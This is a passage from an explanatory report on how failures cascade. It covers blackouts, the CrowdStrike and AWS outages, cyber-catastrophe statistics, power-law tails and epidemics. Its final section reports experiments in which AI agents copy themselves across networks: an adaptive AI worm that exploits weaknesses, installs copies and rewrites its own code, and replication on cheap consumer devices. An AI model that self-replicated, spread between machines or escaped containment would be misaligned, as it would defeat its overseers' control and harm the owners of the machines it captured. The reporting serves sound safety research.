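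The automatic defences started but could not help. They cut off customers when generation runs short, which reduces the load on the lines but does not lower a high voltage. A similar defence might have contained the 2003 failure, where the voltage was too low. An automatic response can act in time and still fail if its designers planned for a different kind of cascade. The complete blackout came 32 seconds after the first trip, so people had no realistic chance to intervene.

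*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), from the German university FAU, puts the number of people affected at about 60 million. That is probably slightly high, since the affected regions of Spain and Portugal have about 55 million inhabitants. According to Power Peak Digest, Portugal's main grid was working again at 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, about 15 and a half hours after it.

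#### How many people died?

Officials reported eight deaths from the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four were caused by carbon monoxide or fires, after people turned to other sources of light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. They used daily records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without it, allowing for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. They then compared this prediction with the actual number of deaths.

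They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half. They found no clear effect in Portugal, where the estimate was 6, with an interval from −65 to 73. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, but its interval included zero.

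The best estimate is therefore above the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the California law, though the true number could be lower. Over the whole week, the Spanish excess fell to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some of those who died were so frail they would have died within days anyway. Longer periods also include more ordinary days, whose random variation can hide a small effect.

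### How many outages does one outage cause?

The two blackouts are famous because most line failures don't cause anything like them. In *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), Dobson and colleagues measured how often one line outage leads to another. They grouped recorded outages into generations, much as epidemiologists group cases, and found that each outage was followed by an average of 0.28 more in the next generation. By the formula for spread below the threshold, one initial outage therefore leads to an average of about 1.4 outages in total, including the first.

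An average R of 0.28 implies that outages usually don't spread far, but the same records contain many more large cascades than that average would predict. If every event began with one outage and R stayed at 0.28 throughout, only about 0.04% of events would reach ten outages, on the usual Poisson assumption. In fact 0.7% did, roughly 20 times as many. Part of the gap is due to events that began with several outages at once, perhaps in a storm. The rest may come from R rising as a grid loses lines, as it evidently did in Ohio. R may also count outages that followed another without being caused by it, since the same wind can make two lines fail in quick succession.

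Counting only lines can make R look too low. Suppose each failed line causes an average of 0.3 further line failures and 0.3 generator failures, and each failed generator does the same. Counting only the line failures caused by other line failures gives an R of 0.3, although each failure causes an average of 0.6 others. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) finds this kind of underestimate in simulated blackouts. When it counts line failures together with lost demand and cut-off parts of the network, the grid is closer to the threshold than it appears from any one type of failure.

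Based on these figures, an agent's mistake on a grid's control system would usually stay small, but it would be more likely to grow if the grid had already lost several lines.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers running its software. The file crashed the computers, and they crashed again whenever they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were affected. Television stations went off the air, airlines grounded flights, and hospitals cancelled appointments.

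The CrowdStrike failure was fan-out with an R of zero, meaning that one source sent the faulty file to many machines and none of them passed it on. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC, and the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Machines that were switched off during that time were not affected.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. A computer that crashes on starting usually can't download a correction, so in most cases someone had to start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Repairing 8 million machines at 15 minutes each would take one person about 2 million hours, or a thousand years of full-time work. The repairs went much faster because thousands of organisations worked at once, each with its own staff. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that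 the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so recovery was probably slower among the ones that did.

The insurer Parametrix used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The estimate does not cover smaller or foreign companies. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million. The total loss would be below $1 billion only if Parametrix's estimate were more than five times too high.

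A mistake that was live for little more than an hour caused ten days of repairs and billions of dollars in losses without spreading. An agent that prepares software updates could do the same in one short run. The harm would outlast the run because machines stay broken until somebody fixes them.

### The AWS failure

In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) spread from a database service called DynamoDB to other services that depended on it. AWS rents out computing power, and its data centres in northern Virginia support many websites and apps. According to AWS, two automated processes that update address records interfered with each other late on 19 October, Pacific time, and left DynamoDB's record empty. Other programs could no longer find the database.

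Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but failures continued. The system that starts new rented computers used the database to keep track of its physical servers, and many of those entries had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all and fell so far behind that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks began to fail on network equipment that was working properly and took it out of service, until AWS switched off the automatic removal. The main services recovered about 14 hours after the first errors.

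The AWS outage closely resembled a grid failure. One component failed, the backlog overloaded another, and protective systems disconnected working parts. Customers' own services failed too, often because their programmers had assumed that the Virginia region would always be available. The cascade was limited, since most of AWS's other regions kept working, though some services elsewhere relied on Virginia.

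### What would turn an outage into a catastrophe?

None of these events came close to the global threshold of 800 million deaths. If a ten-hour blackout hit every country at once and killed people at the rate estimated for Spain, about 27,000 would die, which is about 1/30,000 of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take a far higher death rate, and the most obvious way that could happen is if the power stayed off for much longer.

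Deaths probably do not rise in proportion to the hours without power, because people live on stored supplies at first. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first of these ran out. Portable oxygen machines last two to eight hours on battery, and at least one person died when a home ventilator failed. Mobile phone masts worked until their batteries were empty, and in some areas calls to the emergency number did not connect. Most filling stations could not pump fuel. Hospitals had generators, but many lacked secure access to more fuel. Food and drinking water would matter much more after a week than after ten hours.

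The season also matters. Konstantinoudis and Riou note that the Iberian blackout came in mild weather, and they estimate that all deaths in Spain rose by 2.4% over three days. They cite a study that linked the August 2003 blackout to a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in other deaths.

#### Restarting a grid

Most power stations need electricity from outside to start up. After a total collapse, operators have to begin with the few stations that can start alone or import power from a neighbour. Engineers call starting a station without outside power a black start. Operators then connect stations and customers piece by piece, keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later. Portugal began with two of its own stations and later got help from Spain.

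heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that during the restart, some black-start units failed to start and several distribution companies had trouble communicating with grid operators and large customers. Both problems would be worse in a wider blackout. If France had also lost power, Spain would have depended on its own black starts, and engineers cannot coordinate a restart for long without working telephones.

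This suggests a second threshold, during recovery. If the grid restarts before batteries and fuel run out, repair gets easier every hour as services come back, but after a later restart it could get harder every hour. Nobody has seen this happen across a whole continent, so it is hard to say where the threshold lies or whether careful planning would remove it.

#### Spare parts

Restarting quickly also requires equipment that still works. Large transformers are the usual worry, because manufacturers build many of them to order and each can weigh hundreds of tonnes. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for them. Utilities keep some spares and have agreements to share them, which should be enough for a few simultaneous failures but probably not for hundreds.

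The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 do not appear to have burned out many large transformers. Both grids were running again within hours or days, which would have been impossible with that much damage. Relays prevented much of the damage by disconnecting equipment before it could be harmed. Those disconnections also spread the failure, so a grid that disconnects equipment readily has more widespread blackouts but much shorter ones.

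Disconnection also limits how far a collapse can spread. The rest of Europe separated from Spain within seconds and was almost unaffected. On 4 July 2025, a line failure in the Czech Republic began an eight-minute sequence that, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), cut the country's consumption by about 28%, but the collapse spread no further. Grids with no alternating-current connection to each other can't spread a collapse in this way. A worldwide blackout would need separate triggers in many places, or a common fault in equipment they all use.

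#### Does a long blackout need a persistent opponent?

In every case above, the failure stopped spreading long before the repairs were finished. The size of the harm then depended on how quickly people made repairs compared with how quickly supplies ran down, and the repairs were generally much faster. For someone who accepts the consistency premise, this is probably the best argument the blackouts offer. To keep the power off, an AI would have to keep undoing the repairs, which means pursuing a harmful goal for weeks against people trying to stop it.

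The argument has two gaps. First, a run could destroy equipment before it ends, and the long wait for replacements would then prolong the outage without a persistent opponent. Existing grid protection makes this much harder than causing a blackout, and neither the 2003 nor the 2025 blackout is an example of it. Second, the failure could also stop the people who do the repairs from working. If a faulty update on the scale of CrowdStrike's had stopped the computers of Spain's grid operators, telephone companies and fuel suppliers on the morning of 28 April, recovery would have taken far longer than 16 hours even with no one opposing it. How much longer would have depended on how many of those organisations used the same software and how much of their work they could still do by hand.

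## Statistical records: how large such events have become

The worms, crashes and blackouts described so far are famous because they did so much damage. They show that such events are possible, but they are little help in estimating how often such events happen or how likely a much larger one is. Researchers need complete records for that, including the events most people have forgotten.

### Cyber catastrophes since 1998

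Insurers have kept detailed records of hurricane and earthquake losses for decades, but nobody had a comparable public record for cyber events until Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, began compiling one. His *Rewriting History* (2026) counts 24 cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024. To qualify, an event must have cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. The second condition excludes the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax because only one company was attacked.

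"Catastrophe" is an insurance term here. Johansmeyer (2026) notes in his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* that the United States alone has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them fairly small. His threshold is close to the $1 billion in California's law, and 22 of his 24 events exceed $1 billion.

The 24 losses total about $356 billion, adjusted for inflation. The table shows the four largest events, the three catalogued worms discussed earlier, and the most recent entries.

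| Event | Year | Estimated loss in 2025 dollars | How it reached its victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $73 billion | Copied itself by email |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $72.8 billion | Copied itself by email |
| Klez | 2001 | $39.6 billion | Copied itself by email |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $32.3 billion | Copied itself by email |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $13 billion | Software update, then company networks |
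| WannaCry | 2017 | $5.2 billion | Copied itself between Windows machines |
| Slammer | 2003 | $2 billion | Copied itself to random addresses |
| Four events together | 2023–2024 | $5.3 billion | Failures or break-ins involving shared suppliers and software |

The four email worms account for 61% of all losses, so self-copying code has caused most of the recorded damage. But the last self-propagating events in the catalogue are WannaCry and NotPetya. In the four events since then, harm fanned out through a shared product or supplier: the CrowdStrike update, break-ins through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK, two companies whose customers depended on their systems.

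Losses have also fallen steeply. About 82% of the total occurred from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the catalogue's average loss of $14.8 billion per event. Johansmeyer suspects that defences have matured, but he lists the cause of the decline as an open question.

#### How good are the figures?

Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of his sources are weak. He found 93 estimates in 20 sources, several of which are popular articles listing the worst viruses of all time. Some sources probably copied their figures from one another, so matching estimates may not be independent. For example, the seven estimates for Slammer lie between $750 million and $1.2 billion before adjusting for inflation, but they may be similar because of copying.

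The evidence for the largest losses is especially thin. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, Johansmeyer chose figures at or near those of mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. Estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and he uses $38 billion. If he had used $4 billion, the catalogue's total would fall from $356 billion to about $291 billion. The steep decline in recorded losses since 2004 may therefore be partly due to less exaggerated estimates.

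Recent estimates are not much more reliable. For the CrowdStrike outage, Johansmeyer uses $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate, because the higher figure was inconsistent with what insurers expected to pay. He estimates the total for the four events of 2023 and 2024 at $5.3 billion, but a few months earlier, *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) had estimated it at $8 billion to $10 billion.

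#### Are cyber losses too easy to undo?

Even if the figures are too high, Johansmeyer argues, they are small next to other disasters. Natural disasters cost about $320 billion in 2024 alone, close to the total for 27 years of cyber catastrophes. (His slides give $635.8 billion for the same year, which would make the gap wider still.)

*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) argues that cyber catastrophes are less severe because their damage is easier to reverse. A cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours, and operators mostly had to switch things back on. Hurricane Ida in 2021 left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without electricity for more than a week. It destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to reach and replace. Johansmeyer thinks this difference sets an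 upper limit on what a cyber event can cost.

The argument is good for past events but weaker for the worst possible one, because a much wider worm could also disable the kind of outside help that Maersk relied on. Johansmeyer himself expects potential losses to grow as more of the economy depends on computers. But anyone who predicts a cyber event on the scale of a major war or pandemic has to explain why it would be so much harder to repair than the previous 24 events.

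### The $3.5 trillion scenario

The Lloyd's insurance market in London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major financial payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2023), about ten times the total in Johansmeyer's catalogue. The loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme.

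Nobody has observed such an event. The researchers constructed a scenario they call "hypothetical but plausible" and modelled how much economic output would be lost. Johansmeyer's figures come from reported losses, so they measure something slightly different. The $3.5 trillion is an average over three versions of the attack, weighted by how likely the researchers think each one is. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion.

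CyRiM (2019), a cyber-risk research project based in Singapore, described an earlier scenario that comes closer to self-propagating harm. In it, malicious software forwards itself to everyone in a victim's contact list and scrambles the data on 30 million devices within 24 hours. The estimated cost ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019). The top figure is about $6,400 per device, close to what Maersk lost for each machine it rebuilt. The assumed cost per machine is therefore reasonable, and the scenario's plausibility depends mainly on whether a worm could still reach 30 million devices in a day.

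Johansmeyer finds the $3.5 trillion scenario hard to believe because it would require a single event more than ten times larger than all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined. But the absence of such an event so far is weak evidence against a rare one. Lloyd's gives the three versions of the scenario a combined probability of 3.94%. Its announcement says this is the chance over five years, but the figures match the return periods it also gives, such as once in 30 years for the mildest version, only if they are annual. Even at 3.94% a year, the chance of 27 years without such an attack is about one in three, and it rises to about 80% if the 3.94% covers five years.

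The record can't confirm the scenario either. The people who built the scenario set its probabilities by judgement, and the catalogue contains no event on that scale to check them against.

### Why a few events dominate the total

Processes that grow by multiplying can be quite likely to produce an event ten times larger than any before it, though such a jump is practically impossible for some quantities, such as human height.

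Suppose 1,024 outbreaks each begin with one infected computer. Each active outbreak doubles in size every day, and at the end of each day responders stop half of them. On the first day they stop 512 outbreaks of 2 computers each, on the second 256 outbreaks of 4, and on the third 128 outbreaks of 8. By the end of the tenth day, two outbreaks of 1,024 computers each remain, and responders stop one of them.

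The 512 smallest outbreaks infect 1,024 computers in total, the same number as the 256 that stop on the second day or the single outbreak that stops on the tenth. Someone who watched a random 50 of these outbreaks would probably see none that infected more than 100 or so computers and would badly underestimate the damage. The average also keeps rising with more data, from about 11 computers per outbreak for the first thousand to about 21 for a million, because a larger sample is likely to include a larger outbreak.

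Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. In the most common kind, a power law, the chance that an event reaches at least size x is proportional to

x^(−α)

where α is called the tail exponent. In the example α is 1, so outbreaks ten times as large are ten times as rare. At α = 0.7 they are only 5 times as rare, and the total harm from each tenfold range of sizes is about twice that from the range below it. At α = 1.3 they are 20 times as rare, and each range contributes half as much as the one below it. If α is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of events, the average is infinite. Between 1 and 2 the average is finite, but estimates of it are very unreliable.

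In this example, the tail exponent α equals d/h, where d is the time an outbreak takes to double and h is the time responders take to stop half of the outbreaks still running. If h stayed at 24 hours and outbreaks doubled every 12 hours, α would fall to 0.5, and outbreaks ten times as large would be only about three times as rare. Faster spread or slower response therefore makes extreme events much more common, even if most outbreaks remain small. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) similarly argues that a pandemic's growth rate can vary in an ordinary way while the number of deaths has no well-defined average.

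Real outbreaks eventually run out of targets, so the power law must stop holding somewhere below the size of the susceptible population, but it is hard to know where.

### Blackout sizes

Blackouts are among the best-recorded cascades because North American utilities must report large ones to the government. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found a power-law tail in 15 years of these reports. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extended the record to 22 years, from 1984 to 2006, and corrected the sizes of several of the largest blackouts.

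The estimated α for the grid that covers western North America is 0.98, with a margin of about 0.10. Scaled up to 200 years, the record would contain 441 blackouts above 500 megawatts (MW), 243 above 1,000 MW, 45 above 5,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW. Blackouts above 5,000 MW are therefore about a tenth as frequent as those above 500 MW, as an α near 1 implies.

Carreras and his co-authors compared medium blackouts, from 100 to 1,000 MW, with larger ones. The larger ones are rarer, but if cost rises in proportion to size, they account for more than twice as much expected cost as the medium ones. They also tend to last longer, and on an assumption that allows for this, they account for more than ten times as much.

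A few years of data give a poor estimate of the average blackout size. The long-run average is about 1,500 MW, but a single year's average falls within 500 MW of it only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average does so only slightly more than half the time. If the harms from agents' mistakes had a similar tail, a developer trying to estimate their average would face the same problem, and a few years without a serious accident would barely improve the estimate.

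Carreras and his co-authors also found the timing of blackouts consistent with random triggers whose frequency changes slowly. That fits Watts's model of cascades, in which the shock before a collapse looks like any other.

#### Are grids always near the threshold?

The 2004 paper compared the blackout record with a model of a sandpile, in which grains fall one at a time and occasionally start an avalanche. The pile keeps returning to a slope where avalanches of any size are possible. A power grid could behave similarly. As demand grows, companies run their equipment closer to its limits, and after a large blackout they strengthen it, until growing demand uses up the new margin. If this is right, grids spend much of their time in a state where a small mistake can spread.

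*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes instead that blackout sizes, measured in customers, follow a power law because city sizes do. When a cascade splits the grid into separate parts, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the part that fails. The heavy tail would then reflect where people live, and would not show that the grid was close to a threshold. The paper also cites methods that focus on the largest events and give a finite average blackout size.

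Europe's record fits a power law less well. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) reports that a power law cannot describe all of the data, although the available record was short.

Outage data from local power lines give another reason for caution. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large events*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) studied six years of data from a utility in the northeastern United States. They counted 558 events with at least ten line outages each and estimated an overall α of 1.3. The estimate was about 0.5 for events due mostly to weather, although there were only 29 of these. It was about 2.5 for events due mostly to causes other than weather or trees, so an event ten times as large was about 300 times as rare.

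Storm damage also has a heavy tail, because a big storm brings down hundreds of lines directly, which is closer to fan-out than to a cascade. A heavy tail therefore doesn't prove that the damage spread by itself. The kinds of local failure most like a software mistake seem to have the lightest tail. This is only mildly reassuring about an agent with access to a grid's main control system, because local lines don't cascade the way a national grid does.

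#### Beyond the largest blackout on record

The largest blackout in the record for the western grid cut off 30,390 MW. Losing the whole grid would cut off about 150,000 MW, about five times as much. That has never happened, and Carreras and his colleagues don't know whether it is merely rare or extremely unlikely.

If the power law continued all the way up, the 18 blackouts above 10,000 MW in 200 years would imply about 1.2 near 150,000 MW, or one every 170 years. But in models where R stays below 1, the power law holds only for medium sizes, and the chance of a larger blackout falls off exponentially, so a total collapse might be too rare to worry about. When R is higher in the same models, the largest blackouts can become more likely.

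Simulations disagree about how blackout sizes are distributed. According to Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai Model*, some studies find that nearly every blackout is either very small or takes out a large fraction of the grid. They trace the disagreement partly to how much spare capacity the lines have and how the simulation makes overloaded lines fail. In a grid with few mid-sized blackouts, records of small and medium blackouts would give hardly any warning of a collapse.

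Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied five utilities, with α between 0.73 and 1.47, and thought it unlikely that the costliest blackout had already happened. They extended the trend up to a limit of roughly a total blackout lasting a month. In their later paper, they acknowledge "considerable inherent uncertainty" in extrapolating beyond the largest event seen, but they prefer a rough estimate to none because the largest possible blackouts account for so much of the risk.

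The same reasoning applies to a worm. We can't determine from twenty-four catalogued events whether losses would level off at $100 billion because damaged computers are easy to repair, or could reach the trillions. That depends on how the damage would happen, which a curve fitted to past losses doesn't show.

### Epidemics

None of these records comes close to a tenth of humanity. Epidemics are the only class of self-propagating event with recorded deaths in the millions.

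The best recent example is Covid-19. Official death counts are a poor guide because many countries did little testing or recorded causes of death inconsistently. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated excess deaths, as Konstantinoudis and Riou did for the Iberian blackout, in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. Excess deaths include indirect ones, such as deaths of patients whom crowded hospitals could not treat. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2020 and 2021, quoted in *Force majeure impact on citizen science*, is 14.91 million, which is 9.49 million more than the Covid-19 deaths countries had reported.

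A separate team's paper, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries and territories*, gives a similar total of 15.86 million excess deaths, with 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. Both estimates use models to fill in data for countries with incomplete records, but they would have to be too low by a factor of 50 for the pandemic to come near the global threshold of 800 million deaths.

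Covid-19 is evidence that mass death does not require an adaptive opponent. The virus had no goals, yet it kept spreading while governments closed borders, schools and workplaces, and companies developed vaccines within a year. Mutation gave it some of the advantages of an adversary, but natural selection was enough to produce them. For epidemics, history strongly supports the third and fourth steps of the argument against the consistency premise, at least for death tolls in the millions.

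#### How much worse could an epidemic be?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined deaths from epidemics over the past 2,500 years. They found that the distribution of death tolls has a tail so heavy that an ordinary calculation gives an infinite average. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so they used a method that caps the death toll and gives a large but finite estimate of risk. They recommend that policymakers plan around the extremes and put little trust in averages.

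The same 72 epidemics, which span 2,500 years, also fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compares this distribution with the power law and finds them very close over most of the data. They differ in the extremes, which matter most. The power law has an α of 0.344 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths. Extended without a limit, it implies that about 3% of those epidemics would kill more than 800 million people. The log-normal curve implies about 0.5%, a sixth as many.

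*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) uses records since 1600 to measure the intensity of epidemics, defined as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. This makes epidemics from when the population was smaller easier to compare with modern ones. Intensity had a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71, so epidemics ten times as intense were only about five times as rare. The paper also estimates that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could rise up to threefold in the coming decades, as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases.

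Old death counts are often little better than guesses, and chroniclers were more likely to record a plague that emptied a city than one that killed a few hundred people. The missing small epidemics make the tail of the distribution look heavier than it was. Modern medicine should make some historical diseases far less deadly now, while air travel helps new ones spread. These studies therefore can't give a trustworthy probability of a very large epidemic in a given year, but they do make it hard to argue that Covid-19 was close to the worst possible epidemic.

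### From a digital run to an outbreak

Unlike a computer worm, a biological outbreak can't begin with an agent's last command, because software can't infect anyone. People would have to obtain materials, do laboratory work, deal with failures, and expose others to the result. This deliberate work would continue long after the agent's run had ended, and suppliers, colleagues or the police might stop it.

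The biological route has the most dangerous final step and the weakest connection to a single run. Reaching the release requires a goal, although the spread afterward does not. If the people involved want to cause harm, they, rather than the AI, supply the steady pursuit that the consistency premise requires. This is the serious but familiar danger of helping a malicious person, and preventing it depends more on refusing such help and on physical security than on whether the model has lasting goals.

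An accident would fit the argument against the premise better. Staff at a legitimate laboratory might follow an agent's mistaken advice without anyone having a harmful goal. But the staff would still have to do the work, and their checks would have to miss the mistake, so the agent's run would be only one of several causes. Automated laboratories could involve fewer staff, leaving fewer chances for someone to notice the mistake.

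*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much AI helps with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made things worse, to 2.6.

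The trial suggests that doing laboratory work is much harder than knowing about it, and that a model's score on written biology questions is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with its help. But so few people in either group completed the whole sequence that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. It also took place in the summer of 2025, and current models are considerably more capable.

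In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because an expert can use advice that a novice can't carry out. Well-resourced groups also already have laboratories, trained staff and an aim that lasts for months, all of which a bounded run lacks.

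## Controlled experiments: AI agents that spread between machines or through other agents

Copying software takes no laboratory work, unlike starting a disease outbreak. Since 2025, several research groups have released AI agents on closed networks and measured how far copies spread. In the most recent tests, the agents worked out how to get into each machine as they reached it. The four worms from Morris to NotPetya could not do this because each carried a fixed set of methods.

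An AI agent is also much harder to copy than a worm. A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and software that uses them to produce text. To replicate fully, an agent has to find another machine, gain control of it, get a model running there and start a new agent that can do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, so replication tests mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

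### The first tests

Early experiments covered only part of that sequence. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to copy themselves, and neither had to break into a defended machine. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, one model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

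RepliBench, a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute, splits replication into separate tasks. The seven models tested could not yet do all of them. They dealt well with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves on the rented machines and to keep their access. The institute noted that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to replicate. For example, a model that managed each of four steps 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time.

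Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole self-replication sequence in May 2026 on machines where it had planted weaknesses. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, points out that the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Since neither company releases those models' weights, the agents presumably installed an open-weight model on each target.

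In one Palisade run, a chain of copies crossed four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, or 40 to 54 minutes a step, depending on whether the starting machine counts as one of the four. The chain is evidence that a copy can make a further copy, which never happens in fan-out. It is weak evidence about R, because a chain in which each copy makes only one more never grows, and a single failure ends it.

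### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an AI worm that branched. The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, with Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave every machine at least one weakness drawn from public catalogues of weaknesses that attackers commonly use. They released the worm from a single outside machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

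The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Models of that size had done badly in earlier hacking tests. Guan and colleagues thought the models reasoned well enough but lacked technical knowledge, so they wrote software that gave the model relevant facts at each step and recorded what it had already tried.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and put working copies on 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations. Over the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts to attack a machine:

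| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | |
| Right weakness found | 785 | 82% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% |
| Working copy started | 306 | 88% |

The 44% therefore applies only to attempts in which the worm had found the right weakness. Of all attempts, 32% ended in a working copy. The worm still took over most of the network because copies kept returning to machines that had resisted, about 64 attempts per run in all. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the weaknesses it had identified.)

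About two-thirds of the failures to gain control happened because the model picked a suitable method but wrote faulty attack code. A model that wrote better code would presumably fail less often, so the success rates probably understate what a newer model could do with the same software.

Three of the weaknesses became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm exploited them using public advisories it received while running. Several times, it also changed its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers had expected that they could not rely on any safeguard within the worm's reach, and placed the containment outside the virtual machines.

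#### How fast did it spread?

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Growing from one machine to about 17 takes four doublings, so the number of copies doubled about every 30 hours, far more slowly than with Slammer or even Code Red.

We can turn this into a deadline for defenders. If copies never stop working and their number doubles every 30 hours, each one makes a new copy about every

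30/ln 2 ≈ 43 hours.

If defenders removed copies after less than 43 hours on average, R would be below 1, even on a network of only vulnerable machines. The real limit is probably somewhat shorter, because the 30-hour average includes the later days, when fewer easy targets remained.

The worm may also have spread faster in the main runs than it would in practice, because all copies used a shared pool of GPUs that was already working. Guan and colleagues did not have enough GPUs to give every simulated network its own. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its own model and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

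Most of the machines the worm captured could not run the model. Copies on those machines sent their prompts to a captured machine with a GPU. A worm of this design therefore needs to capture at least one powerful GPU before it can run without its author's hardware. Companies have bought millions of suitable GPUs, but most home and office networks don't contain one.

### Able enough or small enough

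In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether AI worms could live on consumer devices instead of in datacenters. They tested several parts of the problem separately. Anthropic, where both work, published the results on 12 October.

A copy that arrives on an unfamiliar machine has to get a model running there, which is fiddly work even for a human engineer. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got one running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small development boards to data-centre servers. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report, notes passed on by earlier generations raised the success rate of such installations from 45% to as much as 84%.

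The researchers also bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 100-token command would take more than four minutes to generate.

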